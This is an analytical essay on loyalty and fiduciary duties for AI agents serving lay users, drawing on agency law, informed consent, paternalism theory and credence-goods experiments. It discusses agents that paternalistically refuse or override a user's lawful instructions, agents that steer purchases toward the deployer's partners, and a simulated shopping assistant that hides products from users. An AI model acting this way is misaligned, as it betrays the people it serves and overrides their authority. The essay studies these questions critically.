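The rule on diminished capacity covers clients whose ability to make considered decisions is impaired, which is a much narrower condition than not knowing the law. Almost everyone who hires a lawyer is a layperson, so if ignorance were enough, lawyers could override nearly all their clients. The rules for lawyers therefore support having an AI agent explain things to users who cannot evaluate its work, but give little support to letting it override them for that reason.

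AI agents do raise a new problem about capacity. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that an agent with access to someone's accounts could infer cognitive decline that the person never disclosed. It might notice unpaid bills and duplicate orders before the family did. Under the Restatement, a principal's loss of capacity ends a human agent's authority only once the agent has notice, not just a suspicion, that the loss is permanent or that a court has confirmed it. The principal can also sign a document beforehand that preserves the authority. This caution is even more justified for software. If an agent with a million competent users acted on suspicion and wrongly suspected 1% of them of dementia, it would start treating 10,000 people as incapable of running their own affairs.

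### Three standards for financial advice

US financial regulation has used three standards for people who advise the public, and each would apply differently to the woman's savings. Suppose an adviser can offer her two seven-year products that are identical except that one pays half a percentage point less and earns the adviser a commission. The product with the commission would cost her $400 a year, or $2,800 over the full term.

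The weakest standard is suitability. A broker needs a reasonable basis to believe that the product suits the customer's age, finances, time horizon and need for ready cash, so he should ask about the roof. But if seven years suits her, both products are suitable, and he can recommend the one that pays him.

Since 2020, brokers who recommend securities to ordinary investors have had to meet a best-interest standard. They may not put their own interests ahead of the customer's, and they must consider reasonable alternatives. A broker who recommended a lower-paying product would struggle to defend the choice. But the duty generally ends once the broker has made the recommendation.

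Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty that covers the whole relationship. When the client is paying for continuing advice, that duty includes monitoring. If interest rates rose sharply in the third year of a client's investment, such an adviser might have to tell her that it was now worth paying an 8% charge to leave it.

Which standard applies depends on the seller and the product, and hardly at all on how much the customer understands. For example, a seven-year product with exit charges may well be a fixed annuity, and those mostly fall under state insurance rules. The three standards differ greatly, at least on paper, and economists have tried to measure whether the stricter ones lead to better purchases. None of them allows an adviser to override a customer who insists on a bad product. All three also centre on advice, whereas an agent that simply buys the product is closer to a manager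 with discretion over the customer's account, who would generally owe the full fiduciary duty.

### Who would owe the duty for an AI agent

An AI agent cannot owe these duties itself under existing law. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. The proposals for AI therefore have to make a person or company responsible, and they differ on who that should be.

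Benthall and Shekman place the duty on the operator. They focus on organisations that are, or may become, fiduciaries and that serve clients through software. In their procedure, designers first understand the setting, identify the principals, and work out their best interests, combining these if there are several principals. Designers then build a system that serves the principals loyally and meets the field's standards of care. Benthall and Shekman take no position on which AI systems the law should cover.

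Riedl and Desai worry most about the deployer, the company that provides the agent to the user. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys it for $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item for less than her limit and may never learn about the lower price. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training aims of making models helpful, honest and harmless don't address this problem. They want companies to add loyalty to the user to those aims as a matter of good practice.

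Lange puts the duties on the developer, meaning whichever company controls the feature in question. If one company trains the model and another decides when it should intervene, each owes duties for its own part. Lange argues that a company undertakes these duties by designing an assistant that appears attentive and concerned for the user, which invites her to rely on it, and that the company cannot escape them by disclaiming them in its terms of service. His account covers extended relationships with hosted assistants but not models that people run on their own computers.

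Genasci Smith and colleagues would bind both developers and deployers, but only while an agent acts with a user's delegated authority, and at first only in fields such as health care and finance. They propose four obligations:

- Companies must disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
- Their agents must not steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
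- Companies may use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Lange thinks the facts of the relationship are enough to make it fiduciary. Genasci Smith and colleagues think US courts are unlikely to agree, because an agency relationship requires the principal to directly control the agent's actions. They conclude that Congress or regulators would have to create the duty. Both could be right, because Lange's claim is mainly about what companies owe users morally and how they should organise themselves.

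### The AI AGENT Act

The most concrete proposal is Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft published that June. It would let people appoint an agent to act for them on online platforms with more than 50 million US customers. The platforms would have to give the agent access. In return, the agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense or use her data for advertising. It would have to protect that data, act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and keep real-time records that she could see on request. Companies offering agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

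Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, 2026). It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The firm's summary of the introduced version lists much the same duties.

Read literally, the Warner draft places these duties on the software, since it defines a "custodial user agent" as a software-based agent. The provider's own duty is to maintain reasonable measures to make the agent comply, and the draft attributes violations to the provider when they form a "pattern or practice". A company would therefore be more clearly responsible for repeated bad purchases than for a single one. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent errs, for example by answering a request for "a good hotel in New York" with a much more expensive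 room than the user expected. The draft's definition of a provider also includes people who run an agent for themselves, so a hobbyist would apparently have to register with the FTC and take on fiduciary-style duties with himself as the beneficiary.

The draft forbids an agent from managing a user's affairs in any way that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user". It also forbids acting against her directions or reasonable expectations. Suppose the woman reads about the 8% exit charge and tells the agent to buy the seven-year product anyway. Buying it could break the first rule, because she might foreseeably need the money early, but buying something else would break the second. Doing nothing seems to break neither, because both rules concern what the agent does with her accounts.

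She also could not release the agent from the first rule, because the draft bars waiver by "any form of user consent". An ordinary human agent would have to follow her instruction. A court might let the AI agent follow it too, by holding that a mere chance of leaving early is not harm that "will result". But a cautious company would still have a reason to make its agent refuse, and she would bear the consequences if the refusal was wrong.

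The records that the draft requires mainly help people see what the agent did. The draft lists no duty corresponding to the lawyer's duty to explain under Rule 1.4.

### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

Critics of these proposals often object that nobody can punish software. Riedl and Desai note that human agents behave well partly because they face financial and even criminal penalties. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that the duty should therefore fall on companies, which have assets and legal personality. Companies can be punished, but someone still has to detect the breach. Fiduciary law depends heavily on reviewing the agent's conduct afterwards, and a user who paid $450 instead of $425 has no reason to ask for a review. Even if she found out, $25 would be too little to sue over.

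For that reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues don't rely on private lawsuits. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and major departures from instructions. Such reports would help with deleted emails, but less with the affiliated hotel, because that booking looks successful to everyone. Outside testers could do better by giving an agent the same shopping task many times, with and without a commission on offer. Researchers have begun to test agents' loyalty in similar ways. The Warner draft would allow independent bodies to certify agents after periodic assessments. How much that protects users depends on whether the assessors run such tests or just read the company's policies.

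A harder objection is that a company's duties to its users can conflict with its directors' duties to shareholders. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries" towards the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a company that depends on advertising has a permanent interest in capturing its users' attention and data. According to Lange, they were also concerned that such duties would be difficult to enforce at scale and that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures.

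Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have never included breaking the law, so a statute protecting users would only limit how companies may pursue profit. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point about health care and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This seems right as a matter of law, but companies would still have an incentive to favor shareholders over users. Amazon's shopping agent can buy from competing websites, but Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

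The incentive may also be harder to isolate in AI than in other fields. Lange lists fiduciary law's three ways of dealing with a conflict of interest, in order: eliminate it, neutralise it so that it doesn't affect the fiduciary's judgment, or stop the activity. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so she can disclose it or give it up. If a company trains a model to keep users engaged, the conflict shapes the model's judgment itself. Lange accepts training on signals that track real benefit to users. He regards satisfaction scores as an imperfect substitute, and thinks using them becomes disloyal when a company knows they mislead but doesn't correct them because that would reduce engagement. A company would be in much the same position if it trained its agent on approvals and knew that its customers were catching a smaller and smaller share of the agent's errors.

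Lange's standard would be demanding for an assistant funded by advertising but much less so for one funded by subscriptions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects Warner's bill to push companies towards subscriptions and flat fees. The bill also partly addresses the worry that fiduciary duties would crowd out stronger measures, since its stated purpose is to promote competition and make it easier for consumers to switch services.

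### Vague duties and the power to override

Courts can apply a phrase like "best interest" only after the fact, but programmers need something more definite. Defenders of fiduciary law regard the vagueness as useful, because a duty that covers whatever the contract left out cannot be spelled out in advance. More specific rules also develop under the general ones over time. Sitkoff (2024) separates the broad duties of loyalty and care, present in every fiduciary relationship, from subsidiary rules that vary by field. Benthall and Shekman give examples, such as a lawyer's duty to protect a client's confidences and a trustee's duty to keep trust property separate. Their suggestions for AI assistants include clear notice of possible conflicts, transparent objectives and adequate requests for the user's input.

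Specific rules work less well for people with unusual needs. One subsidiary rule, the prudent investor rule, ties a trustee's duty of care to modern portfolio theory. Benthall and Shekman observe that this rule replaces people's idiosyncratic interests with a general expert standard. An agent built to such a standard would probably give the retired woman a sensible mix of assets that she could sell at any time. That mix would be wrong for her if she wanted to keep her money out of her son's reach. The alternative is to learn her interests from her choices, but a lay principal's choices are unreliable evidence of what she wants.

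A duty to serve someone's best interests can also become an excuse for overruling her. Of the four duties, obedience rules this out, but care, taken alone, seems to encourage it. Lange addresses the problem by adding a duty of good faith, which limits the grounds on which a company may use its power. He imagines a developer that believes its users would be better off if its assistant resisted their requests more often, and changes the assistant accordingly. The developer announces the change, explains it honestly and expects to lose business. Lange still counts this as a breach, even if the developer is right about what is good for its users, because they never authorised it to act on its own view of their good. He makes exceptions for changes that the law requires and for those that prevent abuse or protect children and third parties. In other cases, he would have the company justify the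 change more fully and consider offering it as a setting.

This is the clearest defence of lay principals against protective software in any of the proposals, but it covers only changes to a product that people already use. Lange gives developers wide latitude in the original design, on the ground that users sign up for the system as it is. A company could therefore launch an agent that refuses every savings product with an exit charge, and the duty of good faith would give its customers no grounds for complaint. The duty of candour would require the company to tell them about the policy, but a lay principal might not understand from such a notice that she was giving up an extra $800 a year.

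## Informed consent and the arguments over protecting people from their own choices

Lawyers must explain matters well enough for a client to decide, and fiduciaries must disclose what would affect a client's judgment. Neither rule settles how much explanation is enough, or what to do if the client still doesn't understand. The most developed answers come from medicine's work on informed consent. Informed consent is permission given voluntarily by someone who is able to decide and has understood what matters to the decision.

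*Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article, lists seven elements of informed consent identified by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The patient must be competent and must decide voluntarily. The doctor must disclose the material facts and recommend a plan, and the patient must understand both. The patient must then decide in favour of the plan and authorise the doctor to carry it out.

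The retired woman with $80,000 easily meets several of these conditions. According to *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2020), the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions, and unfamiliarity with savings products would be a poor reason to doubt her competence. Nobody is threatening her, and she asked the agent to move the money. The weak points are disclosure and understanding. If the agent buys the seven-year product without mentioning the exit charge, it has disclosed too little. If it pastes in the contract, she may not understand it. An approval prompt renews her authorisation, which was already fairly clear.

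### What a doctor has to disclose

In 1959 a surgeon named William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence replied "not anymore than any other operation". The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. Spence testified that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and that telling patients about this risk was bad practice because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

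In 1972, most American courts followed professional custom and required a doctor to mention a risk only if other doctors normally did. The D.C. Circuit rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence*. The judges doubted that any real custom existed, and said that relying on one would let doctors decide how much their patients could know. They also thought that the decision to tell a patient about a risk was often not a medical judgment. Under their test, a doctor must disclose a risk if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's situation, as far as the doctor knows or should know it. Severity counts as well as probability, so a small chance of paralysis may qualify. The court left a jury to decide whether Dr. Spence should have disclosed the 1% risk of paralysis in this case.

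The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) took a similar approach and added to it. Nadine Montgomery was diabetic and had a 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. Her doctor's policy was not to mention this risk, because the doctor believed that most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section and that this would be against their interests. Montgomery's son was born with serious disabilities. The court ruled for her, holding that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The court took this addition from an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other.

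The judges also refused to make disclosure depend on the patient's questions, because patients who know least are the least able to ask. They said a doctor does not fulfil the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature.

For AI agents, a standard based on professional custom would require almost nothing, because no profession exists to have formed the custom. The patient-centred test is easier to apply. A reasonable retiree would want to know that leaving early costs $6,400. The test also covers what matters to the particular patient, which could require a lot of an agent that reads its user's email. If a roofer has sent the retiree an estimate, the agent has good reason to know that the exit charge matters to her, and it should mention the two together. An agent that answers every question honestly and accurately but volunteers nothing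 would fail the test.

### When informing fails

The law allows doctors to treat patients without informing them in a few situations, including emergencies. Under the D.C. Circuit's rule, the patient must be unable to consent, and the harm from not treating her must be imminent and greater than the harm the treatment threatens. Even then, the doctor should try to reach a relative. Under a similar rule, an agent could reasonably freeze its user's account if it noticed someone draining it while she was on a flight. But it could not buy the seven-year product just because the advertised rate expires at midnight, since missing a good rate is not a serious emergency and she can probably answer a message.

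Doctors also have a "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health. Both courts saw that this exception could defeat the duty to disclose, and they said it does not allow a doctor to withhold information because the patient might refuse a treatment he thinks she needs. Montgomery's doctor had done roughly that. Neither judgment would justify the behaviour of the shopping assistant in Emmons and colleagues' simulation, which did best by hiding products from people who chose badly.

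A patient can also waive her right to be told. The UK Supreme Court said a doctor need not discuss risks with someone who makes clear that she would rather not. This exception is important for lay principals, many of whom use an agent to avoid reading about exit charges.

Sometimes a patient still doesn't understand after the doctor has explained repeatedly, and this is common enough that researchers have run many trials of better consent forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three views of such cases. Some philosophers think the consent is invalid. Others think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. On a third view, the consent is valid if the patient knows she understands poorly and wants to go ahead anyway. The third view seems right for many savings decisions. A woman who says "I can't follow this contract, but I want the money out of reach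 until 2033" understands the part that matters most to her.

Ignorance also affects refusals differently from requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a simple factual mistake, with no time to correct it. Her refusal is uninformed, but medical practice still forbids operating on her by force. Similarly, if the woman tells the agent to leave her savings alone because she wrongly believes the new bank is uninsured, the agent can correct her but should not move the money.

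Informed consent gives less protection to her instruction to buy the locked product, because it lets a patient refuse treatment but does not oblige a surgeon to perform whatever operation she requests. An agent that openly declines to buy the product therefore breaks no rule of informed consent. The case against declining has to rest on the duty to follow lawful instructions and on the moral arguments against paternalism.

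### Mill's bridge and Dworkin's insurance

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict an adult's freedom to prevent harm to others but never for his own good. If a man is about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought the onlooker may forcibly stop him, since "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the bridge is merely risky, the onlooker should only warn him, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Mill made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think clearly.

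By this standard, the agent should tell the woman about the exit charge and then do as she says, because it has time to warn her and doesn't know that she will need the money early. Mill also supported compulsory labels on poisons, because he thought no buyer could wish not to know that the bottle is dangerous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would be expensive and would sometimes prevent people with a legitimate use from buying the poison. The same objection would apply to an agent that insisted on proof of a pension before buying any locked product.

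Mill had less trust in people's decisions about their distant future. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), quotes an exception from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*: the presumption that people know their own interests is weaker when they decide irrevocably now what will be best for them much later. A seven-year commitment is such a decision, although an 8% exit charge makes it expensive to reverse rather than irrevocable. Mill also thought contracts about money were perhaps the only ones that people need not be free to withdraw from.

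Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty of action for reasons that concern only her good. He does not count laws that require sellers to disclose facts, because they leave the buyer as free as before. On this definition, warning the woman is not paternalistic.

He finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that people know and care about their own interests more than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable whatever one chooses. AI may weaken the first argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the prospect of patients refusing treatments that language models reliably predict they would be glad to have had. An agent with ten years of someone's bank records might likewise predict her need for cash better than she can. But even perfect predictions would not weaken the second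 argument, or the objection that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control.

Dworkin thinks some paternalism is justified. People know that they are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or upset, so it would be rational for them to agree in advance to certain restrictions, as a kind of insurance. He finds such agreement most plausible for decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse, and for decisions made under great stress, for which he suggests a waiting period. Because this agreement is hypothetical and would give the authorities almost unlimited discretion, he adds two limits. The authorities must prove the harm, on the principle "better two men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". They must also use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive.

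In discussing smoking, he distinguishes people who don't know the risks, people who know them but can't stop, and people who know them but don't give them proper weight. He allows some coercion for the last two groups but recommends education and warnings for the first. The woman who has never heard of exit charges belongs in the first group.

### Feinberg on choices that are voluntary enough

The philosopher Joel Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which interferes only with choices that may be uninformed or not truly voluntary, but he rejected hard paternalism. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg thought a choice could be less than fully voluntary because the person was under threat, unable to think clearly, reasoning badly, or mistaken about a relevant fact. In Feinberg's view, a choice deserves respect if it is voluntary enough,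 and the standard rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm.

On this account, the woman's ignorance of the exit charge makes her instruction less than fully voluntary. A possible $6,400 charge on $80,000 of savings is also large enough to matter. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes a 1971 passage in which Feinberg allows temporary intervention to find out whether a choice is voluntary. The agent may therefore hold the order, but only while it asks her whether she knows about the charge. If she does, or if she learns of it and still wants the product, further obstruction is hard paternalism, even if she may regret the choice when the roof leaks. Feinberg gives the present self authority over the future self, even when the future self will predictably disagree.

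Feinberg was writing about criminal law, whereas an agent that declines to place an order doesn't punish anyone. If it tells her that it has declined and she can buy the product on the bank's website, she has lost little freedom. If it buys something else without telling her, she has lost more, because she doesn't know there is anything to object to. An archived Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism lists lying and withholding information that a person has a right to among the clear cases of interference.

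Arneson thinks that Feinberg made the best case against hard paternalism and that it fails. He argues that any right can be overridden when respecting it would do enormous damage and infringing it would do very little. If the woman wanted to bet all $80,000 on a football match next month and understood the odds, Arneson's reasoning could justify making her wait overnight, while Feinberg's could not once her understanding was clear. But the two would agree about the savings product, where the possible loss is moderate and a refusal would cost her $800 a year.

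### Protection that costs careful people little

The economist Colin Camerer and four co-authors offered a way to compare such measures in *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003). They call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little or no harm to people who don't. Their examples include default settings, clearer information and cooling-off periods. Let p be the share of people who would make the mistake, B the benefit to each of them, I the cost to each of the others, and C the cost of running the rule. Leaving aside any effect on companies' profits, the rule is worthwhile if

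p × B > (1 − p) × I + C

The savings figures show how much the choice of measure matters. B is the $3,600 a buyer loses by leaving halfway through. If the agent refuses to buy the product for anyone, I is the $5,600 missed by each buyer who would have stayed to the end. Refusal is then worthwhile only if more than 61% of buyers would have had to leave early. Taken literally, Dworkin's ratio of two people ruined to one unjustly restrained would raise that threshold to 67%.

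Suppose the agent explains the charge and waits two days before buying. If the product pays 5%, the delay costs each buyer about $22 in interest. The delay is worthwhile if just 0.6% of buyers realise in that time that they will need the money and change their minds. At least on these figures, a two-day wait is a hundred times easier to justify than a refusal. But it achieves nothing if nobody reads the explanation, and a user who had to wait two days for every purchase would soon switch to another agent.

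### Whether a layperson can always be overruled

If a mistake about a relevant fact makes a choice less voluntary, and a lay principal nearly always lacks some relevant fact, then soft paternalism leaves almost any instruction she gives open to challenge. An agent would follow the same instruction from an expert, so the people who most need agents would have the least authority over them.

The most direct reply is that if someone doesn't know a fact, you can tell her. The man at the bridge is restrained only because nobody has time to shout a warning and he could have no plausible reason for wanting to fall. A consumer agent can almost always send a message, and people have many reasons for locking money away. The reply is weaker when an explanation doesn't work, but the woman needs to know only that the money is tied up until 2033 and what it costs to get it back, not how the bank prices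 the product. Most adults can understand that if someone explains it plainly.

Another reply is that competence means being able to understand and weigh an explanation, not already knowing the subject. Bioethicists judge it decision by decision, so someone may be competent to choose a savings account but not to manage a complicated trust. This standard protects most laypeople, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the required level of capacity may vary with the intervention. If it rises with the stakes, a person's authority is least secure in the decisions that matter most to her. The agent would also estimate those stakes, and it would be prone to question her competence only when she disagreed with it and to accept a hasty "yes" to its own recommendation. A fair check would apply the same test of competence whether she agreed or disagreed.

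People may also reasonably choose to rely on someone else's judgment. A customer who lets a mechanic choose her brake pads has not surrendered her autonomy. She can make that decision well without understanding brakes if she knows that the mechanic is competent and honest. But a lay principal often can't judge competence or honesty either, so her reliance is reasonable only if something other than her own inspection supports it, such as a licence, a record of past results or a duty that somebody enforces.

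### Agreeing to a goal before anyone knows the steps

In medicine, a patient usually knows which operation she is agreeing to. A user who asks for "somewhere safe that pays more" authorises a goal, and the agent works out the steps afterwards. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, people who give consent must understand what they are authorising. The user understands her request, but she has never heard of the seven-year product that the agent treats as covered by it.

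She cannot approve everything in advance. Surgical patients don't approve each stitch, and since 2018 US regulations have let people who give blood for one study agree to its use in unspecified future research. But bioethicists are usually wary of "carte blanche" consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for full, specific consent grows with an intervention's risk and impact, how much it depends on personal values, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. The choice between two ways of transferring the money scores low on all of these factors. The seven-year lock scores high on most, and higher if the agent's maker earns a commission. So her original request could cover the transfer method but not the lock.

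Asking her to approve each step would not solve the problem by itself. She might approve opening an account, linking her bank, moving $80,000, and then selecting the "maximum rate" option, without any mention of seven years in the four prompts. She needs to hear the result of the whole plan before the first step that would be expensive to undo.

The timing matters because consent normally includes the right to change one's mind. Mill opposed enforcing a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting his choices is his liberty, which this choice would end. A savings product is a much smaller matter, but an agent that can find one, apply and sign within minutes may leave its user no chance to withdraw unless it pauses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more favorable to a waiver that the patient can take back, such as "decide for me unless I ask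 to take over". For a lay principal, this works only if the agent tells her in advance about decisions she might want to take over. Otherwise she is like Montgomery, who could not ask about a risk that nobody had mentioned.

A user can also ask for protection in advance. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Similarly, a woman might tell her agent to refuse any transfer to her son, even if she later begs for one. An agent that then refuses her is following her own instruction. She may want the locked savings product for the same reason, in which case an agent that steered her away from it for her own good would be denying her the protection she wants against her own later choices.

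Odysseus asked his crew to tie him to the mast, and he knew why he wanted that specific restraint. Users who accept terms of service that let an agent "act in the user's best interests" have not asked for a specific restraint or decided why they want one, and most will never read the clause.

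## Studies of human experts whose clients cannot judge them

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether competition, reputation and enforced rules keep experts honest when clients cannot check their work. Researchers have also posed as customers to see how real experts behave.

### Cheating in a laboratory market

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran the first large experiment on credence goods, in which 936 students traded as buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had a problem that was equally likely to need a minor or a major repair. The seller posted a price for each repair and only learned which one the buyer needed after the buyer agreed to trade. A repair that worked was worth 10 points to the buyer. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one cost 6. If the buyer declined to trade, each of them received 1.6 points. Four points were worth one euro.

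Sellers could cheat by doing a minor repair when the buyer needed a major one (undertreatment), doing a major repair when a minor one would have worked (overtreatment), or doing a minor repair and billing for a major one (overcharging). Some groups played under a liability rule, which required the seller to fix the problem. Others had a verifiability rule, which required the seller to bill for the repair actually done. The remaining groups had both rules or neither.

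In theory, either rule should be enough. Under verifiability, sellers would do best to charge 6 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one. They would then earn 4 points either way and have no reason to choose the wrong repair. The students behaved quite differently:

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Possible gains achieved | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Buyer's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
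| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% | 1.00 |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | impossible | 1.06 |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 75% | 2.12 |
| Both | 82% | 81% | impossible | impossible | 2.37 |

Verifiability made almost no difference. Without liability, buyers earned less on average than the 1.6 points they would have had by refusing to trade. Liability fixed most of this, although buyers paid about 10% more for their repairs.

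Verifiability failed largely because of how sellers set their prices. Only about 4% of their price pairs gave them the same margin on both repairs. The most popular pair was 6 for a minor repair and 8 for a major one. This looks fair because an honest seller and the buyer would each gain 4 points from a minor repair and 2 from a major one. But the larger margin on minor repairs gives the seller a reason to undertreat.

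Some sellers were also dishonest when both repairs had the same margin. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 points from either repair, while the buyer gets 6 points after a minor repair and 2 after a major one. Sellers who posted those prices did the major repair needlessly 38% of the time. Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers, and could make the earnings equal without losing any points themselves.

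These results are evidence against the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the old part in the trunk. Two of the three researchers had endorsed that advice in their 2006 survey, but after the experiment they concluded that it could not solve the problem. Receipts and action logs from an AI agent also provide verifiability, so they too may do little to improve the agent's choices.

However, the liability rule was stronger than any real law, because the computer removed the option of undertreating. Customers had a perfectly enforced guarantee rather than a right to sue. Dulleck and colleagues point out that courts often cannot verify an outcome, such as whether a patient is still in pain, and that outcomes also depend on what the customer does. A company could guarantee that its agent will file a refund claim by the deadline, but it would struggle to guarantee that a savings product is right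 for someone, because nobody may know that until the person suddenly needs the money, for example to fix a leaking roof.

### Why reputation and competition did little for quality

In some groups, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before but couldn't see how those sellers had treated anyone else. With neither rule in force, this raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%. Buyers were more willing to trust sellers, even though sellers were no more likely to do the repair a buyer needed. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation may even have harmed buyers by making them too trusting.

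Half the buyers in this market needed only a minor repair, so a seller who always does the minor repair satisfies all of those buyers. They learn nothing about what would have happened with a harder problem. In the groups without liability or reputation, buyers traded in 57% of rounds after a repair that worked, and in 32% after one that didn't. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found much larger benefits from reputation, but in a market where buyers always found out about poor quality. Customer ratings of AI agents probably have the same weakness, because an agent that handles easy requests well and hard ones badly could collect excellent reviews from people who have only made easy requests.

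Competition also affected what buyers could see. When buyers could compare the prices of four sellers, 73% of them traded even with neither rule in force, and prices fell by about two points. But sellers undertreated 73% of those who needed a major repair, and the market achieved only 13% of the possible gains. When liability ensured quality, competition raised buyers' average earnings from 2.12 points to 4.56. Competition was then so fierce that sellers would have earned more by staying out of the market. Verifiability, reputation and competition together achieved 46% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for liability alone.

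Even in the market with no safeguards, 27% of sellers did the right repair in every round. However, a similar share always did the minor repair and charged for the major one, and buyers could not tell these sellers from the honest ones in advance.

### Undercover customers

Evidence that Dulleck and colleagues collect from actual markets suggests that real experts sell unnecessary services, even though their training, licences and professional pride might make them behave better than students playing for a few euros. One US government survey estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. In Switzerland, the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Overtreatment may not explain the whole gap, because doctors may also be healthier or warier of surgery.

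Undercover visits give better evidence, because the researchers know what the customer needs. The economist Henry Schneider used them to study garages, and found needless repairs, neglected urgent defects, and bills for work that was never done. A team led by Loukas Balafoutas took 348 taxi rides in Athens, with passengers posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. The type of fraud depended on what the passenger seemed not to know. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill if the passenger seemed not to know how fares worked.

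Lay customers who do some research and show it can still end up worse off. *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media* describes a field experiment in which customers brought computers to repair shops, sometimes with a diagnosis they said they had found online. A correct diagnosis did not lower the price, and a wrong one more than doubled it. Deferring to the customer by carrying out the repair she asked for was the more profitable policy for shops in this experiment.

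### Advisers who agreed when it paid them

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) tested whether financial advisers correct their clients' mistakes. Schoar later told a committee of the US Congress that many advisers live on the fees their customers generate, and that honest advisers may find it hard to compete when customers are poorly informed. The researchers trained people to pose as clients with different invented portfolios, and sent them on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area.

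Some of the clients were chasing returns by moving money into whatever had recently gone up, which is usually a mistake but generates trades and fees. Others held a lot of their employer's stock, which is risky but earns an adviser nothing. A third group held well-diversified index funds with very low fees, which is sensible but unprofitable for an adviser.

Advisers generally failed to correct clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced the ones that earned them money. They encouraged clients who chased returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a cheap, diversified portfolio. Both the encouragement and the disagreement matched the advisers' own interests, so a client would have learned very little about whether her adviser was serving her from how often he agreed with her or challenged her.

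The visits took place in one city in 2008, before brokers had to meet the best-interest standard. But sales records from across the annuity market support the same conclusion. A variable annuity is a retirement product whose value depends on investments, and insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive ones. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

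### What happened when brokers owed a fiduciary duty

Advisers who owe a fiduciary duty may give better advice only because better advisers accept the duty. To measure the duty's effect, economists need cases where the law changed or differed for reasons unrelated to the advisers' quality.

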